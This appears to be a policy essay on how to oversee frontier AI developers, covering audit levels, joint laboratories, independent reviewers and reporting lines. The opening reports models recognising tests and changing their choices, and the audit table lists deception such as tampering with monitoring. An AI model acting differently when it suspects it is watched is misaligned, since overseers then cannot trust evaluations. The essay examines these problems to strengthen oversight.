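A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion does change behavior by examining models' internal activity, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were 32% to 36%.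 As cheema points out, we can't tell from these figures whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, an overseer can learn almost nothing from a clean result about how it behaves elsewhere.

### What the current proposals offer

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. They describe four levels of audit and give rough costs and January 2026 estimates of when each would be feasible.

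| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
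| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so such an audit might have missed NIF's overrun unless somebody mentioned it in an interview. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo, but they are frank about what the lower-level audits would miss.

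Proposals for joint laboratories are mainly about who would control the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. CERN is a common model, but Chatham House notes that it has mainly provided expensive equipment for basic research, which is quite different from controlling a dangerous product.

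Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* takes as its model Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Under the proposal, every country with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Nobody outside the project could train frontier models. The United States would run the laboratory from day to day, and other members would influence only a small number of decisions, partly to avoid bureaucracy.

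This arrangement would avoid ITER's difficulty in getting seven members to agree on a date. But it would make the smaller members more dependent on what the laboratory told them, because they would have few votes and no rival laboratory to compare it with. They would need strong reporting arrangements, and six can be drawn from the science projects.

### Analysts who read the routine reports

NASA headquarters misread Webb's red ratings for two years, and the Department of Energy did not study the Super Collider's cost reports until GAO asked. An overseer of AI developers needs analysts on its own staff who compare each report with the previous one, notice when a threshold has changed and ask about anything missing. Analysts at California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, could start with the risk summaries that large developers send every three months.

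The amount of material would be a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. A government office searching records on this scale would also need AI, preferably a model from a different developer, since a model may be biased about its own behavior or that of related models.

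Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the work themselves. That is a good argument for hiring auditors, but someone in government still has to understand their reports. The Department of Energy received GAO's warnings about the Super Collider's control system and still had no reliable data a year later.

At a joint laboratory, large members could employ their own analysts, as the United States did when it worked out a more realistic date for ITER. Smaller members could share a team that reported to all of them.

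More oversight can also slow the work without adding insight. The Super Collider had four levels of management, and they communicated badly. The analysts should therefore read the documents the developer already writes for its own managers, and request a new report only when those lack the information they need.

### Higher estimates that reach the overseer unaltered

Officials overruled high independent estimates for both the Super Collider and the Webb telescope. Congress received the Super Collider estimate within months, but nobody was required to send it the Webb estimate. If an outside evaluator rates a risk higher than the developer does, the overseer should receive the evaluator's own figure and reasons, along with the developer's reply. The overseer would not have to accept the higher figure, but it would know about the disagreement.

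Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to a company's board and executives and, "in some cases, regulatory bodies," with a summary or redacted version for the public. "In some cases" is too weak when the auditor and the company disagree about a serious risk. METR, for example, thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of its early warning thresholds, and a regulator would need that conclusion more than the board would.

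Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic notes that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies. They suggest adopting a practice from company mergers, in which a small team reads confidential papers in an isolated system and takes no part in decisions that could exploit the information. An overseer often doesn't need the most sensitive details. For example, if an evaluator puts a risk at 5% and the company puts it at 1%, the overseer needs to know both estimates and why they differ, but not how to repeat the experiment.

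Governments might misuse the information as well. An intelligence agency that reads a report warning safety regulators that a model is unusually good at hacking might want to use the model for that purpose. The law could allow such reports to be used only for safety decisions and require a record of who reads them, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether an intelligence agency obeyed.

A joint laboratory could reduce this danger by sending the estimate to every member at the same time, so no government could use it privately first. ITER's council let only a few people see its 2013 assessment, but the summary leaked.

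### Interviews without managers present

On the Super Collider, the project's own review staff sat in on GAO's interviews, and GAO thought employees might have held back. Auditors of an AI developer should choose whom to interview and speak to them alone. They should also interview many people, because a manager can easily guess the source of a complaint if the auditors spoke to only three members of a team.

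These interviews widen with each audit level. At level 1, the auditors ask key staff how the company is organized. At level 2, they interview people in several departments to check whether decisions follow the written policy, and at level 3 they can question anyone relevant. Brundage and colleagues reserve the most open access for the expensive levels, but private interviews cost little, and a developer could allow them even in a short audit.

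Evaluators who work in a developer's offices and on its computers can see more documents, but employees may not feel that a conversation there is private. Evaluators therefore need somewhere else to meet employees and a communication channel the company cannot monitor.

Some employees at a joint laboratory might expect to return to jobs in their own governments. They might speak more freely to an interviewer from another country, if the notes did not go to their home ministries.

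An employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so auditors should use what employees tell them to decide which records to request, and be cautious about relying on it alone.

### Reviewers who set their own scope

The Department of Energy told the National Ignition Facility's outside reviewers not to examine the supporting research, and the project manager edited their draft. OpenAI likewise limited METR to seven questions about the Hugging Face break-in, though METR could at least tell readers about this limit.

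Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors widen an investigation as they learn more. Companies could correct factual errors, and the final record would include their objections, where appropriate, and the auditors' replies. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors can. The published report should also list any important change to the draft that the company requested, so that readers can tell a correction from a softened warning.

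These rules would not help much if the auditors depended on the developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that it works in a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. The objection about authority is the strongest, since a company that invites reviewers can stop inviting them. The social ties are harder to judge, because people who know the field well enough to find problems will often know the people they are reviewing.

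OpenAI's version of the arrangement is more limited. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's head, had promised in September.

An auditor can also depend on a company for money. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees tied to the result, but concede that an auditor could still hope for repeat business. In other industries an auditor may have to show that no single client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but that limit might be impractical with so few frontier developers. At level 3, somebody other than the company would have to pay the auditor. The overseer could meet that condition by hiring auditors with money from a levy on all developers.

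The White House accord's year-end deadline makes these questions urgent. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assessments asks who will audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Both have a professional interest in a market for accredited audits, but the need is real, since nobody checked the firm that called NIF the best-managed project it had seen.

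A joint laboratory's council could appoint the reviewers, as ITER's does. But ITER's council also decides the scope of the review, so it can leave out its own conduct. The reviewers should be able to add questions without a council vote.

### A second line that adds to the first

The department lost its routine checks on the Super Collider when Watkins set up a direct reporting line to himself. NIF's advisory council reported only to the laser director. A second reporting line should take the same news to someone else, and the first should stay in place.

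At a company, the head of safety testing could send serious findings to the chief executive and a board committee at the same time. Outside evaluators could send theirs to the overseer too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, has proposed that evaluators inside each frontier developer report incidents, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. To have comparable power, the evaluators would need a legal right to report to the overseer and to stay even if the company wanted them gone.

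Employees need a way to report concerns without going through their managers, who may be the problem. Brundage and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers at the higher levels, and cash rewards for revealing hidden information. Rewards might attract some false or exaggerated reports, so the overseer would need staff to sort through them.

The safety chief of a joint laboratory could report to both the director and the council, and only the council should be able to dismiss the chief. This matters especially under Forethought's plan, where one country would run the laboratory. If that country controlled the chief's job, the other members might hear only what it wanted them to know.

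A second reporting line slows the work only if the people on it must also give their approval. They should receive copies of the reports and be able to ask questions, but the decision should stay with the managers responsible for it unless the overseer has the legal power to intervene.

### Agreed consequences for a warning

Livermore's managers had reason to think that reporting the overrun would hurt them, and Mars Sample Return lost its support after an early warning. An AI developer that cannot predict how an overseer will respond to bad news may likewise think it safer not to report it.

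Suppose reporting a problem would delay a release and cost a developer $200 million, and the problem has a 30% chance of coming out anyway. Reporting is cheaper than hiding the problem only if the fine for hiding it exceeds about $667 million ($200 million ÷ 0.3). New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. But if the first response to a report is a brief restriction that costs the company $10 million, a fine of about $33 million is enough. The example uses invented costs and odds and ignores the company's reputation and conscience, but it shows why a mild first response can produce more honest reports than a severe one.

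An overseer and a developer could agree in advance on the steps that follow a warning. A preliminary warning might lead to two weeks of extra tests and tighter limits on use inside the company. If the tests confirmed the danger, the release would wait until an outside reviewer accepted the remedy. Concealing the problem would always bring a heavier penalty than reporting it. The same steps should apply to every developer, or a company that reports trouble will lose customers to rivals that keep quiet.

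The audit proposal covers part of this. An audit's conclusion would expire or weaken when an important condition changed, such as the model's version or its safeguards. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change should count. Until they do, developers and overseers will have to negotiate the triggers, and developers will know more about which ones their models are likely to reach.

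The members of a joint laboratory could agree that a serious warning pauses the training run for a fixed period while outside reviewers examine it. The pause should begin without a vote, because if it needed a simple majority, a country with 52% of the votes could block it alone. Only the safety chief or the reviewers should be able to start a pause, because a member government might invent a warning to delay work it disliked or to bargain for more control. A government might also exploit a genuine warning, for example to demand access to a dangerous model. Written rules about what each member may do during a pause would make such a demand easier to refuse, though probably not if it came from the country that ran the laboratory.
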